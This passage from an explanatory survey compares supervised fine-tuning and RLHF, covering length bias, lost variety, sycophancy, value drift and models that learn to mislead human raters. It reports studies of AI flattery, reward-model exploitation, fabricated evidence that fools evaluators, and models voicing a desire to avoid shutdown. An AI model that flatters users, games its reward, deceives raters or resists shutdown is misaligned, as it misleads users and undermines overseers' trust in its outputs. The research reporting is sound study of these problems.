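The last stage is the closest to RLHF, although DeepSeek-V3 judged the 66,000 pairs of answers used for the helpfulness reward instead of people doing so. The AlpacaEval score rose by 25 points in this stage. The score on Arena-Hard, another test judged by a model, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, but DeepSeek had used that test's prompt format when collecting its preference data, which may have raised the score.

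These gains seem to conflict with Sharma and colleagues' finding that feedback adds little after good SFT. The supervised data had included general examples from DeepSeek-V3's own training set, so the judge probably wasn't much stronger than the source of the demonstrations. DeepSeek used a much stronger base model and applied reinforcement learning to newly generated answers, and either could explain the difference. It used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer training with them could teach the model to exploit the reward model.

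Even R1-Zero's base model had some indirect exposure to assistants. DeepSeek says it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Liu, Chen and colleagues found this base model less inclined to answer questions unprompted than Qwen's, so the exposure didn't turn it into a finished assistant. The exposure may still have given reinforcement learning a better starting point than LLaMA's pretraining data would have in early 2023.

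## Controlled comparisons of generalisation, variety, length and flattery

The assistants compared so far mostly differed in several ways at once. Some research groups have instead taken one SFT model, added a preference stage and measured the change in a particular trait. In these experiments, RLHF usually made answers longer and better rated, and made summaries less varied. Its effect on flattery was mixed. It also made wrong answers harder for people to catch, although much less so when the reward was accurate.

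### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, best-of-16 sampling and RLHF using the 7B LLaMA model. They trained summarisers on the Reddit data from OpenAI's 2020 experiment, then tested them on Reddit posts and news articles. For general requests, they used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for studying training on human feedback. Including best-of-16 helps separate the effect of the human judgments from that of the training algorithm.

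GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers. The researchers calculated a generalisation gap, which is the win rate on familiar inputs minus the win rate on unfamiliar ones. A model that wins 50% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news has a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap is useful because a model can beat another on unfamiliar inputs just by being better overall.

RLHF beat SFT on every test set, but its generalisation gap was clearly smaller on only one. All three methods had similar gaps in summarisation and on AlpacaEval, a collection of varied requests from public datasets. RLHF did generalise much better to instructions with several linked steps, such as listing the contents of a first aid kit and explaining why each item is important.

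Kirk and colleagues suggest that this could explain why RLHF models seem so much better in practice, since real users' requests often differ a lot from the training data. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one test set and one family of models. The SFT model was also trained on answers from text-davinci-003, so the result shows only that RLHF can improve on distillation from an RLHF model.

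The summarisation results also depend heavily on GPT-4's judgment. As a check, human labellers judged each model's answers to 25 inputs per test set. On news, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the references 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, whereas the labellers preferred each model's summaries 30% of the time. With 25 inputs, the standard error on a 30% win rate is about 9 points, so RLHF may still have been better, but the human ratings don't confirm it.

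The researchers repeated the summarisation experiment with OPT, another family of open models, at five sizes. They trained the models on some kinds of Reddit post, such as short ones, and tested them on others, such as long ones. At the largest size, best-of-n did best, followed by RLHF and then SFT. However, the summaries were scored by a reward model trained on the same collection of human comparisons, which favoured best-of-n and RLHF because both optimise for such a model.

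Best-of-16 also beat RLHF in the LLaMA summarisation tests, but RLHF did better on general requests. The summarisation result fits OpenAI's 2020 evidence that much of the improvement came from the reward model.

### Variety within and across prompts

To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. If $O_i$ is the set of summaries for post $i$, $y_{i,1}$ is the first summary in that set, and $D$ measures the variety within any set, their two scores are

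$$\text{per-input}=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}D(O_i),\qquad \text{across-input}=D\big(\{y_{1,1},\,y_{2,1},\dots,y_{500,1}\}\big)$$

A model that gives the same summary every time it sees a particular post has very low per-input variety. It can still have high across-input variety if its summaries of different posts have little in common. Low across-input variety is closer to the mode collapse that Janus described, where a model writes in much the same way whatever the prompt.

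$D$ has three versions. The first counts the different sequences of up to five words, with a correction for length. The second converts each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracts the average similarity between the lists from one. The third uses a model to check how often sentences from the summaries contradict rather than imply each other.

RLHF greatly reduced per-input variety in wording and meaning, and reduced across-input variety by much less. The LLaMA models did not differ meaningfully on the contradiction measure. In the OPT models, RLHF reduced per-input variety on all three measures at every size.

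Across inputs, best-of-16 outputs varied in wording and meaning at least as much as SFT outputs. The reward model therefore can't fully explain why RLHF outputs varied less across posts. Reinforcement learning may have moved the model further from the SFT model than best-of-16 did. By the formula given earlier, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only about 1.8 from the SFT model.

More surprisingly, as the KL penalty $\beta$ increased from 0.01 to 1.0, summaries got worse and per-input variety fell. In theory, a strong enough penalty should return the model to its SFT starting point, which had more variety. The drop in variety suggests that PPO wasn't reaching the optimum of its objective, so the theory is a poor guide to how much variety a real training run will preserve.

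All of this evidence concerns short summaries. Initial tests on general requests found no meaningful differences in variety, but Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work badly on long answers, especially when RLHF makes them even longer.

It is unclear whether improving ratings has to reduce variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) suggests that at least some of the loss is avoidable. Its modified version of RLHF produced more varied answers than ordinary RLHF on a test of general requests, and GPT-4 gave those answers higher scores for all three models tested. Because the comparison was with ordinary RLHF, it doesn't show that the method restored all the variety of an SFT model.

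SFT can also affect variety. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* tracked a series of models through each training step. It reports that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs. A researcher who measures only one of these could easily attribute a loss of variety to the wrong stage.

### How much of the reward is length

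In OpenAI's summarisation experiment, length differences explained about a third of RLHF's advantage over SFT. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that length had a much larger effect in some other settings. They trained 7B LLaMA models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human ratings of answers to general questions, and Stack uses readers' votes on technical answers. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both answers, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse.

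To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the two models within each band:

$$\text{non-length gain}=\sum_b w_b\,\big[\bar r_{\text{PPO}}(b)-\bar r_{\text{SFT}}(b)\big]$$

Here $\bar r(b)$ is a model's average reward for answers in band $b$, and $w_b$ is the share of both models' answers in that band. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, whichever model writes them. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises by 0.6, but the non-length gain is zero.

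| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens, SFT to PPO | 100 to 230 | 203 to 257 | 59 to 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| PPO's win rate against SFT | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of 8 SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The share is higher for Stack, perhaps partly because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit, which left PPO less room to lengthen them.

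The length-only runs replaced the reward model with a simple formula:

$$r(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target length. Singhal and colleagues set it at 156 tokens for WebGPT. This reward contains no information about whether an answer is right or useful, yet the resulting models did about as well against SFT as those trained with PPO on preferences. The judges were simulated annotators built from OpenAI's models, which may themselves favour longer answers.

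But longer answers can't be the whole explanation. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons with SFT, while the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. The length-only model also did worse without the KL penalty, even though its answers became longer. The researchers suspect that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to add more description to reach the target length.

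The reward models seem to be the main source of the length bias. They were fairly weak, particularly on WebGPT, where the reward model matched people's preferences 61.5% of the time, compared with 55.7% for always choosing the longer answer. The reward models were most confident when they favoured the longer answer, including in many comparisons where people preferred the shorter one.

Changing the PPO settings reduced the growth in length but never eliminated it. Balancing the Stack comparisons so that neither longer nor shorter answers had an advantage did eliminate it. PPO's answers then averaged 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to make answers longer. The judges preferred these answers to standard PPO's 57% of the time. Balancing worked less well on other data. It left the WebGPT reward model barely better than chance, and the RLCD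 reward model still strongly favoured longer answers.

### Whether human preferences reward flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. (A different Sharma group compared AI feedback with demonstrations.) Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its correct answers. All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but this alone doesn't show that feedback caused the sycophancy.

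The researchers therefore examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or assertive. They then predicted people's choices with

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and $\alpha_i$ measures how much people seem to value the feature. The model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52B preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness was also rewarded by the raters' choices.

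Later work supports a narrower version of this finding. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the same Anthropic dataset and two others. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The preference for validation was often strongest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Human raters thus seem to reward agreement in some situations without favouring flattery in general.

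A small preference in the data could still have a large effect once training optimises for it. To test this, Sharma and colleagues used the preference model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, which combined human judgments of helpfulness with AI judgments of harmlessness. They tracked sycophancy through Claude 2's reinforcement learning and found that some kinds increased, particularly giving more positive feedback on work the user said they liked and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

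Both kinds of flattery were already present when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or SFT probably contributed. Best-of-n sampling with the same preference model made an earlier Claude model less likely to repeat users' mistakes or change its answers to fit their beliefs.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a way to make sense of such mixed results. It proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. The optimum derived earlier gives a simple version of the condition. If every answer either agrees with the user's mistake or corrects it, then

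$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{agrees})}{\pi^*(\text{corrects})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{agrees})}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\text{corrects})}\times\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\big]}$$

where both averages are over the SFT model's answers. Suppose every correction scores 2, while half of the agreeing answers score 3 and the other half score 0. Corrections have the higher average reward, at 2 compared with 1.5. With $\beta$ at 4, the odds of agreeing fall by about 5%. With $\beta$ at 1, they rise by 43%, because stronger optimisation gives more weight to the agreeing answers that score 3. A preference model can therefore reduce flattery under light optimisation and increase it under heavy optimisation. This may be part of the reason why best-of-n and reinforcement learning had different effects in the Claude experiments, but those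 also used different models and prompts.

Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model more directly with 266 common misconceptions. It scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a brief correction 95% of the time. The test was hard because the researchers had used a related preference model to select each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually scored it higher, but it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Human raters also preferred truthful answers overall but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

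Models can also learn flattery from comparisons that contain little visible flattery. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), models trained with DPO learned to agree with users even though agreement was slightly rarer in the preferred answers (5.93%) than in the rejected ones (6.41%). When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. The paper suggests that the signal was spread thinly across many examples. The effect also depended on which pair of models had written the answers. Developers therefore can't rule out learned flattery by searching their preference data for obvious cases.

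### More convincing wrong answers

Most of the evidence that RLHF improves answers comes from people or models rating them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether those ratings become less accurate after RLHF. They used tasks with known answers, so they could measure both how often a model was right and how often people thought it was.

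In one task, a 7B model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7B coding model wrote programs to solve difficult problems. The researchers trained each model with SFT and then with PPO. For the passage questions, they tried two reward models. One was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, and the other was trained on judgments of similar arguments.

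For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that raters usually tested programs with a few simple inputs, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This resembles verifiable-reward training, but the researchers chose a weak check to imitate human raters. The check's results correlated with people's ratings at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

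People then judged 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
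| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Raters judging the model trained with the task-specific reward model were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes for passage questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer checking the RLHF model's programs.

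The SFT model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, sometimes starting with one option and ending with the other. The RLHF model's arguments kept to one option and contained more convincing fabricated evidence, including statistics. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a rater wrote. In one example, only the RLHF program fooled the rater, although it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the SFT program passed 58.3%.

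The researchers also trained models with rewards for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the main problem was the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment doesn't show that SFT would avoid the problem. RLHF may have made wrong answers more convincing partly by making the writing more coherent, and SFT on better-written arguments might have done the same. The time limits also mattered, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and most raters couldn't have read a whole one in three minutes. Still, real preference data often comes from people who spend little time on each answer, and Wen and colleagues warn that developers could therefore mistake a more persuasive model for a better one.

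### Generalisation when answers can be checked

Much of the recent argument about SFT and reinforcement learning concerns tasks where success doesn't depend on human preferences. Experiments on these tasks can show what the training methods do with reliable feedback, but the results may not carry over to RLHF. RLHF relies on a reward model, which may misjudge answers unlike those it was trained on, while a program can still check the answer to an unfamiliar problem.

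*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) makes the best-known claim about generalisation. It tested models on tasks including visual navigation, with rewards based on outcomes. Models trained with reinforcement learning coped with changes to the written rules and visual input, while SFT models tended to keep following the rules from training. But the reinforcement-learning models had also been through SFT, which the paper found was needed to stabilise their answer format.

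*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the memorisation to training prompts that never change. If red means stop in every prompt, a model can learn to stop at red without reading the rule, and will probably keep stopping when the rule changes. With varied prompts and worked reasoning in the demonstrations, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also offers an explanation based on the data, and proposes filtering SFT examples to narrow the gap in models that handle both images and text.

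*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) gives theoretical support for this view. In its simplified setting, each problem has $K$ correct answers, each representing a different method, and an unfamiliar test may accept only some of them. SFT's error on the test is at most of order $1/K^3$ if every accepted method had a probability of at least $1/\log K$ in the training data. This condition is demanding, because with 100 methods the minimum is 22%, which at most four of them could meet. The reward is the total probability of all correct answers, so a model that keeps several methods earns no more than one that always uses a single correct method.

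But better SFT data doesn't always close the gap. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) trained models to predict their own behaviour on one task and tested them on others. Reinforcement learning alone did best, SFT followed by reinforcement learning came second, and SFT alone came last. The paper suggests SFT had locked the models into one answer format. On another prediction task, Qwen3-8B still scored below a trivial baseline after SFT on more varied data, while reinforcement learning took it above.

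SFT also affects how well later reinforcement learning generalises. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on more and less varied demonstrations, then trained with the same reinforcement-learning procedure. On kinds of problem missing from the SFT data, the 7B OLMo model trained on the more varied demonstrations had a 16.9 percentage point higher rate of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts.

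*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) reports something similar for models that carry out tasks on the command line. After SFT on a narrow dataset, reinforcement learning improved results on the training tasks but made the models worse at other tasks, partly because they learned to stop too early. After SFT on a broader dataset, the same procedure improved results on the other tasks as well. The broader dataset, with about 78,000 examples, was also nearly six times larger than the narrow one, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

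Reinforcement learning may also preserve more of what a model could already do. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that online reinforcement learning, which trains on a model's own fresh answers, causes less forgetting. The earlier three-answer example shows how this could happen. If B and C are both correct, reinforcement learning can reach perfect accuracy by dropping A and keeping B and C in their original proportions, with a KL divergence of 1.2. SFT on demonstrations that always give C also reaches perfect accuracy, but with a divergence of 3.0.

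Lambert reports a similar experience from training the open Tülu 3 models, which learned mathematics through verifiable rewards without getting worse at unrelated tasks. Staying close to the original model is also useful when training on human preferences, but the reward model can push the new answers towards being longer, more persuasive or more likely to agree with the user.

### Which stage moved each trait

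| Trait | What moved it | Setting | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality | RLHF raised it above SFT | Summaries and general requests, 7B models (Kirk and colleagues) | Fairly firm with GPT-4 as judge, but with few human ratings |
| Handling unfamiliar requests | RLHF helped most with multi-step instructions | General requests, 7B models (Kirk and colleagues) | Tentative, with one clear result and an SFT model that had copied an RLHF model |
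| Variety of answers to one prompt | RLHF reduced it | Reddit summaries, two model families (Kirk and colleagues) | Firm for short summaries, unclear for long answers |
| Variety across prompts | RLHF reduced it slightly, but best-of-16 didn't | Reddit summaries (Kirk and colleagues) | Moderate, because the effect was small |
| Length | PPO increased it, mainly because of biased reward models | Three sets of comparisons, 7B models (Singhal and colleagues) | Firm on direction, but the share of reward due to length varied widely |
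| Flattery | Present before reinforcement learning, which increased some forms | Claude 2's training (Sharma and colleagues) | Moderate, with mixed effects and one company's models |
| Convincing wrong answers | PPO with an imperfect reward increased them | Passage questions and programming, 7B models (Wen and colleagues) | Fairly firm for raters with little time |
| Coping with changed rules | Reinforcement learning often did better, but varied SFT data could close the gap | Tasks that don't depend on human preferences | Disputed, and only indirect evidence about RLHF |

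## Where a model's values and opinions are set

RLHF can change the opinions a model states as well as its style. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write large numbers of test questions, then put the questions to models trained with different amounts of RLHF. Models with more RLHF expressed stronger political views, for example on gun rights and immigration, and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. But comparing amounts of RLHF can't show how SFT would have affected the same opinions.

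In more recent experiments that follow models through both stages, SFT usually changes stated opinions more than preference optimisation does, but the difference depends heavily on the data and on how hard each stage trains the model.

### Measuring stances during training

For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of their models throughout training and asked each copy the same 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. The questions came from the PRISM collection of human feedback. One was whether "we" should close the gates and stop immigration.

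Each copy wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. (Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o.) For stance $s$ on a topic, the model's score is the average over all its answers, and the drift is the change in that score during a stage of training:

$$v(s)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}p(s\mid x,y_i),\qquad M_s=v_{\text{end}}(s)-v_{\text{start}}(s)$$

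Here $x$ is a question and $y_1$ to $y_5$ are the answers to it. For instance, if the neutral score on immigration rose from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift would be 0.38.

The researchers started with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and ran SFT on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains short tasks with answers written by text-davinci-003.

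SFT on WildChat raised the 3B Llama model's neutral score on immigration by 0.38. The score came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca raised the neutral score by only 0.01 but raised support by 0.15. The other models and topics followed the same general pattern.

Some of this early change may come from the models learning to answer at all. The researchers added "Response:" to the base models' prompts, but a base model that rambles has no clear stance for SFT to change.

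### Opinions inherited from the teacher

The models moved towards the opinions in their training data. Among the WildChat examples related to the test questions, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of the related Alpaca examples were supportive. Both datasets' creators wanted models to follow instructions and weren't trying to teach political opinions.

Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral WildChat examples and classed 62% as refusals and 38% as balanced discussions. They attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers.

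This makes it hard to credit SFT with the neutrality. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 models with RLHF, and Sandhini Agarwal said that ChatGPT learned to refuse during that training. SFT may have only passed that behavior on to the new models.

The teacher's RLHF can't explain everything, though. OpenAI had also trained Alpaca's teacher with reinforcement learning, yet Alpaca pushed models towards support. The prompts probably matter too. A request for a climate campaign slogan calls for a supportive answer whoever writes it, while a chatbot asked for its opinion on abortion may well refuse.

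### How small the later changes were

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models further with PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and trains the model to make the preferred answer more probable per token than the rejected one, by a set margin. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a public set of rated model answers, and from Anthropic's comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

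The researchers conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no" drift. Their own results for UltraFeedback don't quite support that.

| Topic | Change in support, PPO | Change in support, DPO | Change in support, SimPO | Change in neutrality, PPO | Change in neutrality, DPO | Change in neutrality, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
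| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |

With 50 questions per topic, a change of 0.05 may be noise, but a change of 0.20 or 0.27 is less likely to be. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18. The researchers treat a slightly smaller rise of 0.15, from SFT on Alpaca, as a real effect of SFT.

The neutral score also fell in all nine cases. With DPO, opposition rose by 0.10 on both immigration and climate change, accounting for most of the fall in neutrality on those topics. If these runs started from the WildChat model, as the surrounding discussion implies, SimPO reversed nearly half of the increase in neutrality on immigration that SFT had produced. It would be fair to say that these effects were usually smaller than the effect of SFT on WildChat, but "minimal" fits only some of the results, and not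 those for climate change.

The training settings also favoured SFT. Its learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was twice that of DPO and 40 times that of PPO and SimPO. Developers commonly use much lower rates for preference optimisation, so the comparison is still informative about typical training runs, but less so about what each method could do at equal learning rates.

### When both answers express the same values

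Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the similarity of the answers in each preference pair. They measured the distance between the stances of the preferred and rejected answers. For example, if one answer has probabilities of 0.20 for support, 0.70 for neutrality and 0.10 for opposition, and the other has 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10, the distance is about 0.07. The distance between a fully supportive answer and a fully opposed one is 1.41.

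In both preference datasets, the two answers in most pairs were similar, differing mainly in tone, length and writing style. If two answers about immigration are both neutral, training a model on a labeler's choice between them does little to make it more or less supportive of immigration.

To test this explanation, the researchers built a dataset of answer pairs that clearly disagreed. For each of 9,453 prompts, a Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data, the supporting answer was always labeled as preferred, and in the other, the opposing answer was. The table shows the change in the preferred stance for the 3B Llama model.

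| SFT data and topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| WildChat, immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| WildChat, abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| WildChat, abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Alpaca, immigration | Support | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Alpaca, immigration | Oppose | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |
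| Alpaca, economic policy | Support | +0.08 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| Alpaca, economic policy | Oppose | +0.54 | +0.31 | +0.09 |

The DPO results show that preference optimisation can overturn opinions set by SFT. After SFT on WildChat, DPO could make the model support or oppose abortion, and both changes were larger than any SFT change reported above. The researchers say that DPO moves a model only part of the way towards the preferred stance when that stance was rare after SFT. This claim fits the results on immigration better than those on abortion, where opposition rose by 0.90.

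The explanation works less well for the other two algorithms. On climate change, PPO raised support by 0.20 with UltraFeedback but by only 0.05 with the contrasting pairs. SimPO raised it by 0.27 and 0.24, respectively. If similar pairs were the main obstacle, contrasting pairs should have produced larger changes. UltraFeedback is more than six times the size of the contrasting dataset, so longer training may have made up for the weaker signal.

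A model's opinions can also change even when the preference pairs are similar. As described earlier, DPO can teach models to agree with users even when agreement is barely visible in the preference data.

PPO's results depended strongly on the starting model. Starting from the WildChat model, PPO changed no stance by more than 0.14, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. Starting from the Alpaca model, it increased opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54. The researchers found larger changes when they weakened the penalty, so it can limit PPO's effect, but it doesn't always preserve the opinions set by SFT.

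One possible reason is that PPO can only reward answers the model writes. A model trained on WildChat may seldom oppose anything, which would give PPO few opposing answers to reinforce, whereas DPO gets them from the dataset. This can't be the full explanation, because PPO also failed to raise the WildChat model's support for immigration. (The Alpaca results need some caution as well. The paper prints identical changes for its Llama and Qwen models, which is probably a copying error, so the figures may belong to only one of them.)

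### Trying to undo a preference

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can remove an opinion once a model has learned it. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans gave different answers. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

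For each pair of groups, they made eleven training sets. One group's answers made up 0% of the first set, 10% of the second and so on up to 100%. They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the balance of the resulting opinions with

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the questions on which the model's most likely answer matched each group's majority. A score of 0.5 means that the model sided with the two groups equally often.

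The base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, so Liu and colleagues didn't score them. In this test, the models showed no meaningful opinions before SFT, which supports the earlier caution about measuring SFT's effect from a base model.

All five training paths began with SFT, and some continued with DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or both. GRPO, the algorithm described earlier for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, eight in this case.

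Here the reward came from the survey. On each question, the researchers randomly chose one of the two groups' answers as the target, with probabilities that matched the mixture. The model's answer scored between 0.7 and 1 if it matched the target and 0 if it didn't. The researchers didn't use a reward model, so these results are about reinforcement learning but not RLHF in the narrow sense.

To see whether training could undo a preference, the researchers took eleven SFT models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99 and varied the data mixture in the final stage of training. A second round of SFT brought every model to balance with a final mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and the most one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to reach balance. The table shows how many of the eleven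 models couldn't reach balance with any mixture.

| Training path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then SFT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT, then DPO | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| SFT, then GRPO | at most 2 | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 3 | 7 | 0 |

The longer paths were a harder test because the researchers used the original one-sided mixture for every stage before the last. A model on a three-stage path had therefore learned the same preference twice before the corrective stage. The results don't show that combining DPO and GRPO is harmful in itself.

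SFT was responsive, but on the party questions it covered, it left the Llama model an average of 13.8 percentage points further from balance than the training data. Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring, which counts only the most likely answer. If 60% of the examples are Democratic, an ideal SFT model gives the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question, so it would be scored as agreeing with Democrats 100% of the time.

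Liu and colleagues tried to rule this out with a score based on the full probabilities. The effect shrank, most of all for SFT, but remained. But that score has a similar weakness. If Democrats split 52 to 48 on a question and Republicans split 48 to 52, a model that splits 60 to 40 gets the highest possible Democratic score, because it leans further toward the Democrats' preferred answer than Democrats themselves do. So it isn't clear how much of the exaggeration came from the models and how much from the measurement.

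### Why balanced data has different effects

The training objectives predict much of this pattern. Take one question with a Democratic and a Republican answer. Let $q_0$ be the probability of the Democratic answer before the final stage, $q$ its probability afterwards, and $p$ the share of Democratic answers in the final data. The ideal results for SFT and DPO are

$$\text{SFT: }\ \frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\ \frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

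The SFT result doesn't depend on the starting point $q_0$, so balanced data pulls the model to 50%. In DPO, balanced data makes the last factor equal to 1, so the ideal model keeps its original preference.

Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.1. A model that gives the Democratic answer 90% of the time would then need about 55% Republican answers in its training data to return to balance, and one that gives it 99.99% of the time would need about 72%. This matches their finding that stronger preferences took more opposing data to remove.

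GRPO has a different problem. Ignoring the small adjustment for wording, the model's average reward is

$$p\,q+(1-p)(1-q)$$

With balanced data this is 0.5 for any value of $q$, so the model gains nothing by changing. If most answers in the data are Republican, the model gains by switching, but it first has to write a Republican answer. If it gives the Democratic answer 99.9% of the time, fewer than one in 100 groups of eight answers will contain a Republican one. In the other groups all eight answers pick the same option, so training has almost nothing to compare.

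This may be why GRPO worked least well after a one-sided round of DPO. In the experiments that started from balanced data, training sequences that included DPO left the models more confident in their answers than SFT alone did.

### The supervised stage or the supervised method

Bhatia and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the main influence on a model's values. SFT always came first in their experiments, so its effect might come from being first or from how it trains the model.

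Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that SFT's influence comes from the method rather than from being applied first. A second, final round of SFT reliably replaced what the first round had taught, while DPO in the same position kept more of the old preference. If SFT's influence came from being applied first, the first round should have been harder to overwrite. SFT seems to set a model's opinions whenever it is used on data that express opinions.

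But the comparison is confounded because Liu and colleagues also used a learning rate for SFT that was 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO. The equations give a reason to expect SFT to forget the starting point even at equal rates, but they don't show how much of the measured difference came from the larger updates. A better test would compare the methods at the same stage of training, after each had changed the model by the same amount. None of these studies ran preference optimisation directly on a base model, which would show whether it could set opinions if it came first.

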